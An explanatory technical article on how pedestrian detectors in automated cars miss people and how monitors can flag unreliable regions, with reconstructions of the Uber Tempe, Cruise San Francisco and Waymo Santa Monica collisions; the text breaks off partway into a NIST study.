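# How pedestrian detection systems can recognise image regions they have not analysed reliably

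## What a pedestrian detector reports and what a missing detection can mean

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in the images from a vehicle's camera, or in the distance measurements from its LiDAR, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser pulses. Automatic emergency brakes and self-driving cars depend on such detectors. Most current detectors are deep neural networks trained on large collections of images in which human annotators had marked the pedestrians. For each person it finds, the detector reports a box, a class and a score. It reports nothing for the rest of the image, so an empty road and an overlooked person produce the same output. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on LiDAR detectors, describes such a failure as silent because the software that plans the car's path receives no indication that a person has been missed. Researchers have therefore built monitors, which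 run alongside the detector and check whether its current output is reliable.

An estimated 6,529 pedestrians died on US roads in 2025, 8% fewer than the 7,080 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), the latest official figure from the federal road safety agency. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, projected 6,732 deaths for 2025 from preliminary state data in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). Of the deaths in 2024, 76% happened in the dark and 73% away from intersections, and another 71,635 pedestrians were injured that year, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). Worldwide, road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, more than half of them walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*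 (2026). Pedestrians accounted for 274,000 road deaths worldwide in 2021, or 23% of the total, according to *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* from PAHO, the health organization of the Americas. These totals cover all vehicles, the great majority of them driven by people, so they show the size of the problem but don't measure how well detection software performs.

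### From a camera frame to the brake

The first part of the detector, the backbone, turns the pixels of a camera frame into feature maps, grids of numbers that encode visual patterns at several scales. The detector then lays a dense grid of candidate boxes over these maps. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines two well-known designs. For a frame 640 pixels wide and 480 high, RetinaNet keeps all 163,206 candidates, while Faster R-CNN first rates them by how likely they are to contain any object and keeps 1,000. Two small networks then process each remaining candidate. One shifts and stretches the box to fit its contents, and the other gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each class, such as person or car, and for background.

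Almost all candidate boxes cover road, sky or walls. The detector discards every box whose class scores all fall below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, works down from the highest score and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same class. The detector reports only the boxes left after this step.

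A single box shows where a person is but not how they are moving. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into a track and uses it to estimate the person's speed and direction and predict their path. If that path crosses the car's, the control software brakes or steers. When the detector misses a person for a few frames, the tracker can extend the track by assuming that they kept moving as before, but it has no track to extend for someone the detector has never found.

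### Four meanings of an empty patch

When a detector draws no box in part of an image, there may be nobody there. That is the case for most of the image in most frames, so the exceptions are hard to pick out.

A missing detection can also mean that the network responded to a person too weakly. If a candidate box fits a person but its person score is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, the detector discards the box. A lower threshold would keep it but would also let through more phantom detections, which are detections of objects that are not there. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained 44 detectors and determined for each one the highest threshold at which it still missed as few foreground pedestrians as possible. Foreground pedestrians were those in largely unobstructed view and within the emergency braking distance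 of a car at 30 km/h. This threshold was 0.08 for one detector and 0.24 for another. Even the detector with the fewest phantom detections produced 0.48 of them per image at its own threshold, too many for a car to brake for each one.

Detectors can miss a person even when the score threshold is low enough to accept nearly every box. At a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone in the foreground. The highest miss rate was 0.29%, or one of the 348 people in the foreground of the test set. Such misses are rare, but they involve people who are close and in plain view, for whom the detector produced no fitting box with a score above 0.01.

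Miller and colleagues traced where inside a detector people are missed. In some cases no candidate box covers the person, which is more likely in a detector that keeps only 1,000 candidates. In others the candidates fit, but the classifier scores all of them as background. In both cases the detector outputs no box for the person. Three other mechanisms can produce a misleading box: the fitting step moves a good box off the person, the classifier chooses another class, or non-maximum suppression deletes a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score. The output is a poor guide to the cause, since most of the errors that look like misplaced boxes originated in the classifier. In two scenarios in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a paper about a monitor named FAME, the detector labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as another object, such as a statue.

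The last possibility is that the camera had no usable view of the region. Low sun can wash out part of the frame, dirt can cover the lens, or a van can block the view. In another FAME scenario, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames of glare, although the person was clearly visible before and after, and the system gave no internal sign that its perception had deteriorated. A van causes a different problem, because the detector may report the van perfectly, with the right box and a high score, while the output contains no information about a child standing behind it.

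A car can sensibly slow down beside a parked van whatever the detector reports, but not on every stretch of open road where a network might have overlooked someone. It therefore needs a way to tell these cases apart.

### Why the confidence score cannot supply the warning

The detector gives each box a score, which sometimes drops when the analysis goes badly. Scores are well calibrated if they match the observed accuracy, so that about 70 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) observe in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that researchers trying to correct the scores concentrate on objects the detector has predicted and ignore those it has missed.

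Perfect calibration would not close this gap, because the detector only scores the boxes it reports, and a missed person has no box. If a frame contains two pedestrians and the detector finds one with a score of 0.95 but misses the other, the average confidence for that frame is still 0.95.

Riedlinger and colleagues attribute this to training. The loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors while it learns, treats everything outside the annotated boxes as background. It does not require the network to estimate the probability that a given stretch of road is free of people. The low scores of the discarded candidates cannot be combined into a reliable probability for a whole region either, because the standard loss function treats neighbouring locations as statistically independent, which they are not.

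Their own detector is built around that figure. It estimates how densely object centres are likely to lie at each point of the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of objects there, Λ. They model the object centres as a Poisson process, so the chance that the region contains none is e^−Λ. If Λ is 0.05, that chance is about 95%. On their test images, the probabilities were well calibrated and the detector performed comparably to standard designs. However, the method mainly captures ambiguity of the kind present in the training data. Uncertainty about unfamiliar scenes, which is a large part of the concern, needs a separate estimate.

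### Counting misses and warnings

An invented drive of 100 frames is enough to show the usual measures. Eighty frames contain one pedestrian each and 20 contain none.

A detector's box counts as finding a person if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 4,000 pixels and the total area is 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the person counts as found. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.43 and a benchmark records one missed person and one false detection, although the box would still give a car reason to brake.

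Say the detector finds 72 of the 80 people. The other eight are misses, and its recall, the share of real cases found, is 90%. Fraunhofer's overview *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives over 99% as an example of the usual safety expectation. The detector also makes three phantom detections by putting boxes on signposts. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that true negatives, where the detector correctly reports nothing, are not a valid measure for boxes, because one could draw any number of boxes around areas without a pedestrian. The standard benchmark scores are therefore calculated from correct detections, misses and phantom detections.

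Benchmark results can mislead about how well a detector handles nearby pedestrians. Feifel and colleagues found that distant pedestrians dominate the most commonly used benchmark subset. They compared four designs, and the one that came second on that benchmark came last for nearby pedestrians when the only false detections counted were those unrelated to any real person.

A monitor can give every frame a warning score and raise a warning when the score exceeds a fixed limit. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) defines the task as deciding, from an image and the detector's predictions, whether the detector has missed any safety-critical object. Suppose the monitor warns in 15 frames, six of which contain a miss. The monitor's recall is then six out of eight, or 75%. The other nine warnings are false alarms, which occur in about 10% of the 92 frames without a miss.

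AUROC measures how well the warning scores rank failure frames above the others, and it does not require a fixed limit. Pairing each of the eight failure frames with each of the 92 others gives 736 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the failure frame has the higher score. If there are 662 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

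When misses are rare, a much larger share of the same monitor's warnings are false. If one frame in 1,000 contains a miss, then over 10,000 frames the monitor catches seven or eight of the ten misses and raises about 980 false alarms, or some 130 for each correct warning. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* names alarm fatigue as a key challenge for this kind of monitoring. FAME did far better in its own tests, catching 29 of 31 silent failures and raising no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% per scenario, which could mean many false alarms in a week of driving.

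### Kinds of monitor, and the time a warning leaves

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman sort monitors into four families in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. Confidence monitors use the network's scores or estimates of its uncertainty, after some attempt to make these realistic. Performance monitors estimate how well the detector is performing on the current input, which nobody can measure directly on the road because the true boxes are unknown. Inconsistency monitors compare several sensors or methods, such as a detector and a tracker, and fail when all of them miss the same person. Past-experience monitors use stored results, such as the detector's earlier performance at the same location, but weather or roadworks can make these out of date.

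They describe two possible responses to a warning. A car at automation Level 4, which has to operate without a human on standby, can begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. A Level 3 car can hand control back to its driver, though either response takes time.

A car moving at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres for each second that braking is delayed. Braking at 7 m/s², it then needs v²/2a = 13.9²/(2 × 7), or about 14 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead and the brakes take hold after half a second, the car stops in about 21 metres. If they take hold after a full second, the car has only 11 metres left and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 km/h. With a delay of 1.8 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h.

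At 65 km/h, the braking distance alone grows to 23 metres, and the risk of death for a pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times that at 50 km/h, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Poor grip matters as much as speed. Feifel and colleagues assumed a slippery road, with a deceleration of about 2.9 m/s², and 0.4 seconds of processing. Including six metres for a safety margin and the car's front end, they calculated a total of 22 metres for a car travelling at only 30 km/h.

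On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the 12 frames of glare would last 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. With this added to the half-second delay, the car that would have stopped four metres short would reach the pedestrian at about 15 km/h.

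## Three collisions: Tempe 2018, San Francisco 2023 and Santa Monica 2026

A crash investigation can show not only whether a detector found a person, as a benchmark does, but also what the car did with weak or contradictory evidence in the seconds before impact. Published documents provide this detail for three collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians, none of which is a plain case of a detector overlooking somebody in full view. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software in an Uber test car registered an object more than five seconds before impact but never identified it as a person. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi's software tracked a woman for over half a minute and then lost her. In Santa Monica, California, in 2026, stopped vehicles hid a child from a Waymo robotaxi until she ran into the road.

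### Tempe: an object that kept changing class

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at 72 km/h (45 mph). Uber had equipped it with a LiDAR, eight radars, eleven cameras and experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

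The fullest account of the Tempe collision is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators reconstructed the software's output from data recorded during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted movement | Car's response |
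|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | other (LiDAR) | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
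| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

"Other" was the class for unknown objects. The class "pedestrian" never appears in the sequence. The car slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

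NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical file supporting the main report, sets out the rules that produced this sequence. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict a path. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after almost every change the software treated the woman as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

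When the software kept the same classification long enough to build up a new history, a second rule made it predict the woman's path incorrectly. It assigned each class a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, it therefore predicted that she would travel alongside the car. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and counted them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

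Even a correct classification would not have ensured that the software predicted the crossing. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian on that stretch either. It could still project a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting the person as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block.

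The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The car gave her no audible alert when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it feared violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and not just to make an impact less severe.

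Besides the pause, the design also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have led to an impact at about 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no pause, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

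The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, but Uber disabled it in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which makes these results optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, then repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

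The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The NTSB also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against complacency. Five months before the collision, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. In practice only the operator monitored the software, and the alert reached her 0.2 seconds before the impact.

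Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and braked without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber made the changes knowing how this crash had happened. Uber also reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the pause, although its cars were then driving at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

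### San Francisco: a person lost from the track

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver and a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board pulled away from a green light in central San Francisco. The robotaxi was in the lane to the right of the Nissan. A woman had started across the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, carried her along and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. Its driver fled. The robotaxi struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about six metres with her trapped underneath.

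In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation into its dealings with regulators. A partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent was attached. Cruise had hired both firms. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Koopman (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more critical reading and merges the timelines scattered through the two documents.

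The software began tracking the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route and did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. In the robotaxi camera frame showing that collision, the software still labelled her as human. The robotaxi continued at about 28 km/h.

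Continuous tracking ended 2.0 seconds before the second impact. The tracker's usual assumption, that a person keeps moving in the same way, was useless for someone tumbling over the bonnet and roof of a moving car. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect tracking in such a situation. He replies that several earlier events could have served as warnings, including a pedestrian standing still in a traffic lane, the Nissan hitting her and the Nissan braking suddenly. The robotaxi could have slowed down after any of these without knowing her exact position.

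The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. By then it was classifying her only intermittently, but it had separately detected that something occupied the space in front of the car, and this triggered the command. Cruise's software treated an unidentified obstacle as something that might be a vulnerable road user. This was a better rule than the one in Tempe, where the software largely disregarded unknown objects until they were in the car's path. But the command came about half a second too late to prevent the impact, and the robotaxi slowed by less than 1 km/h before it hit her.

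Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. In the analysis that Cruise published, Exponent calculates that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would just have prevented contact. It says a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. It also concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the first collision happened more than two seconds before the last moment for braking. Koopman's view that there was enough time fits those figures better.

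The robotaxi's behaviour after stopping depended more on where the software placed the woman than on how it classified her. Exponent found that the software's track did not match her actual position. The robotaxi's own body also blocked the LiDAR's view of the area close to it. The collision software inferred from the faulty track that something had hit the side of the car. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is. For the supposed side collision, the software instead directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. The robotaxi set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

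The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side wide-angle camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent states that the unstable classification before the impact did not contribute to the car driving on, because Cruise's software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian. If so, a monitor that checked only whether the software had assigned the right class would have missed the error that led the car to drive on.

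The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. A camera had her legs in view throughout the dragging, but it was a wheel-speed check for mechanical trouble that put the robotaxi into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car stopped three seconds later. Koopman notes that without the check it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

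Cruise's first account of the crash, a statement its communications staff drafted for reporters that night, wrongly said the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. The staff did not yet know about the dragging, but the company's leaders knew by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, employees played or tried to play a full video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the employees meant to mislead anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said in a public statement that this was partly for failing to disclose the car's second movement.

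### Santa Monica: a child behind stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. She hurried into the road between that car and the tall Chevrolet Suburban ahead, and crossed into the opposite lane, where an empty Waymo robotaxi was approaching at 27 km/h (17 mph). The robotaxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left and had almost cleared its path. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video from a school camera and the robotaxi.

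Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds the two claims that matter most for judging the detector. Waymo says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the robotaxi slowed to under 10 km/h (6 mph) before it hit her. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives neither a detection time nor an impact speed, so Waymo is still the only source for both claims.

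Waymo also compares its car with a fully attentive human driver, who would have hit the girl at about 23 km/h (14 mph), according to a model the company describes as peer-reviewed. At a typical hard deceleration of 7 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds sooner would account for the difference between the two impact speeds. A computer could plausibly react that much faster, and the difference may have been important for the girl. But the comparison starts when she came into view, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going at 27 km/h past a queue of cars outside a school at that time of day.

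NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question on 28 January. In the opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency asks whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what this one did after the impact. The notice mentions a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account describes an ordinary queue at a stop sign. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and named no probable cause. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its evaluation.

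Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the highest speed from which the robotaxi could have stopped before it reached the girl. Braking slowed it from 17 mph to no more than 6 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking, begun at the same place, would have stopped a car travelling at up to √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, in time. This holds however hard the robotaxi braked, provided that it braked evenly. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but about 12 metres back along the road it was 15 mph. If the robotaxi had kept to the lower limit for a few more car lengths, it would probably not have hit her.

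### How much time a warning would have left

In Tempe, by 3.8 seconds before impact, the software had changed its classification of the woman three times in less than two seconds. A monitor could have counted these changes without an extra sensor. The car was then about 72 metres from the point of impact, and braking at 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's braking limit, would have stopped it in 67 metres.

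A warning to the operator at the same moment would have been less certain to prevent the collision. According to the NTSB, she had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have left her 1.8 seconds to look up from her phone, understand the situation and press the pedal. Exponent estimates that reacting to an unexpected hazard at night takes two to three seconds. She could still have reduced the force of the impact, but only an automatic response by the car could have come early enough to make avoiding the pedestrian reasonably certain.

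Whether such a monitor is worthwhile depends on how often the system also keeps changing its classification of harmless objects. If it did this with every shrub and parked trailer, the car would keep slowing down unnecessarily. Uber reasonably worried about needless emergency braking, but easing off the accelerator for a second or two is less of a concern. A car that slows gently when classifications first become unstable can therefore tolerate more false alarms than one that waits and then has to brake as hard as it can.

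In San Francisco, the robotaxi lost its track of the woman two seconds before impact, which also left enough time to stop. It was about 16 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in roughly five, plus a little for the brakes to respond. But a lost track alone is weak evidence of danger in a city, where people constantly disappear behind vans and other pedestrians. This one deserved a response because another car had just hit her, so a useful monitor would have had to combine the two facts.

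Once the robotaxi had stopped, there was no urgent need to move it, and Koopman argues that it should have stayed still until Cruise's remote assistance centre approved further movement. Staff there connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw on video that the woman had been "flung onto hood", but by then the car was already pulling over. Keeping it still would have blocked some traffic, a sensitive issue for Cruise because the city had complained about its robotaxis obstructing roads and emergency crews. That disruption would have been minor compared with the danger of moving the car while a person who had just been in front of it was unaccounted for.

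A monitor of the detector's reliability could not have warned of the girl in Santa Monica before she appeared, because there was no image of her to analyse. But the queue of vehicles was visible, and software can work out which parts of the road such a queue hides, so the car can set its speed before anyone appears. Working out what is hidden is easier than judging how much glare has degraded an image, a problem that arose in the fatal Tesla crash of November 2023.

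The time available to stop determines how slowly the car must go. Suppose a child comes into view T seconds before she would meet the car, and detection and brake response together take t seconds. At speed v, the child is vT metres ahead, and the car needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop, where a is its deceleration. It can therefore avoid her only if v is no more than 2a(T − t). If a child runs out at 3 m/s from behind a stopped vehicle, and the near side of the robotaxi is passing 1.5 metres away, she reaches its path in half a second. If t is 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s², its speed must not exceed 10 km/h. Moving the car over by half a metre, to give two metres of clearance, raises the limit to about 18 km/h. On a narrow street with less than 0.9 metres of clearance, the child would be in the car's path before the brakes responded, and driving more slowly could only make the impact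 less severe.

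## Disagreement between detectors, frames and camera views

The software in the Tempe car repeatedly reclassified a woman as she walked across the road, and a monitor could have treated those changes as a warning. Such a monitor analyses the same scene more than once and looks for conflicts, which is one of the oldest ideas in this field. The repeated analyses can come from several detectors, from one detector run several times with small random changes, or from successive frames, neighbouring cameras or different sensors. They can also come from two decision rules applied to one network's output, or from a general vision model running beside the detector.

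### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually with the same architecture and training data. Each starts from different random weights and processes the training images in a different order, so the trained networks differ slightly. Ideally, they agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, warns that developers have to test whether this happens, because highly correlated networks give similar answers even when those answers are wrong.

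Monte Carlo dropout obtains several answers from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's internal units at each step to keep the network from learning to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times. The answers vary because different units are switched off in each pass.

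With either method, software must then work out which boxes from the different runs belong to the same object. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) groups boxes that have the same class and overlap heavily. The average of a group gives the object's position, and the spread of its boxes shows how uncertain that position is. Grouping is harder in a crowd, where boxes around different people also overlap. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this difficulty made both methods perform poorly at 3D detection in busy street scenes. Their estimates were mostly overconfident, and extra passes added computing time without improving the results.

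### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

Suppose five detectors each give a score for a person at the same place in an image. Entropy measures how undecided a score p is, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is zero for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at 0.5. The total uncertainty of the ensemble is the entropy of the mean score. Some of it arises because the individual detectors are undecided, and the mean of their five separate entropies measures that part. The remainder is disagreement:

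disagreement = H(mean score) − mean of the five H(score)

Researchers usually interpret the mean entropy as a measure of noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. Every detector may give an uncertain prediction for a blurred shape at dusk, however many similar images it was trained on. Researchers interpret the disagreement as a measure of gaps in what the model has learned, or epistemic uncertainty, which *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes as the part that more training data can reduce. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the formula to work by MacKay in 1992 and later papers by Houlsby, Depeweg and their colleagues.

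| Person scores from five detectors | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise in the data (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 from one, 0.02 from four | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 from all five | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The scores in the first row average 0.5, which gives a total entropy of one bit. The entropies of the individual scores are 0.47, 0.72, 1, 0.72 and 0.47, with a mean of 0.68. Subtracting this mean from the total leaves 0.32 bits of disagreement.

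Five detectors that disagree about a region can have the same total score as five that each give it 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) treats both patterns as reasons to be uncertain, and a car should too. A monitor that measured only disagreement would miss a patch of road that all five detectors scored at 0.5.

When one detector responds strongly and the other four hardly respond, the disagreement rises to 0.51 bits. This is useful if the four have missed a person, but the figure is the same if the one has detected a person who isn't there. If all five miss a person and each gives a score of 0.02, there is no disagreement and very little uncertainty. The detectors could give the same scores for an empty road, so no calculation based on those scores alone can tell the two situations apart.

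Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, glare is noise to a network that receives only a camera image, but adding LiDAR data might remove much of the uncertainty it causes.

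To find misses with the formula, a monitor needs a score from every detector at the same place, including those that reported no box there. Many ensembles discard this information because their developers want to suppress phantom detections. Yang and colleagues multiply the highest score in a group of boxes by the share of runs that found the object. If one run in five finds a person with a score of 0.9, the merged score is 0.18, and a threshold of 0.3 would remove the detection. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, combine several LiDAR networks for detecting cars and require boxes from at least three of them. An object that only two networks find gets no box and therefore no uncertainty value. To catch misses, a monitor would have to keep these minority boxes and use them as warnings.

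### Conflicts between frames and between stereo images

In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues kept such conflicts. They built what they believed was the first complete system for finding a self-driving car's missed detections without human labels, and it needed only one detector.

One part of the system compares successive frames. A tracker follows each object by its appearance and estimates where its box should be in the current frame. If no detector box overlaps the tracker's box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the tracker's box becomes a candidate miss. The other part uses a stereo camera, which takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions. Software calculates how far the contents of each box shift between the two pictures and moves the boxes from the right image into the left. A moved box that matches no detection in the left image also becomes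 a candidate miss.

Many candidates are not real misses. The tracker may have drifted off the object, the calculated shift may be wrong for a small object, or the detection in the right image may be false. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to pick out the real misses. It used 11 features for stereo conflicts and 12 for conflicts between frames, including the candidate's position and size, the number of other boxes overlapping it and their scores.

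They trained the classifier on 12 image sequences from a video game and tested it on 92 others and on KITTI, a collection of real street recordings. They measured average precision, the share of flagged candidates that are real misses, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Depending on the detector, average precision on KITTI was 0.87 to 0.94 for conflicts between frames and 0.77 to 0.88 for stereo conflicts. Flagging every candidate gave 0.65 to 0.87 for frames and 0.54 to 0.81 for stereo. The two comparisons mostly found different misses. With the most accurate detector, the system flagged 1,335 misses from frames and 1,509 from stereo images, and only 493 appeared in both lists.

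These results are for cars, and pedestrians are smaller and change shape as they walk. The average precision of 0.94 describes only how well the classifier sorted the candidates, which did not include misses that caused no conflict. Adding the flagged boxes to the output of the most accurate detector raised its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of boxes that are correct, from 84.0% to 87.5%, a useful gain but smaller than the average precision might suggest. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot find an object that the detector never detects.

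Comparing frames can also reveal a miss too late. If the detector first finds someone ten frames after they step into view, the comparison can't reveal the earlier misses until then, a delay of one second at KITTI's ten frames a second. The method seems better suited to finding a detector's weak points from recorded drives. In recordings from Oxford, the system flagged about twice as many misses per frame at some junctions as at others that looked similar, which a developer could use to decide where to test more.

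### When all the detectors miss the same object

A study from NIST, the US standards agency, recorded the situation in the last row of the table on a real road, though with a stop sign rather than a pedestrian (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). The researchers ran five detectors on the same camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. For each image, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five stop-sign scores. The standard deviation is a simpler measure of disagreement than entropy. They required the mean to reach 0.75 while the car was still far enough away to stop comfortably.

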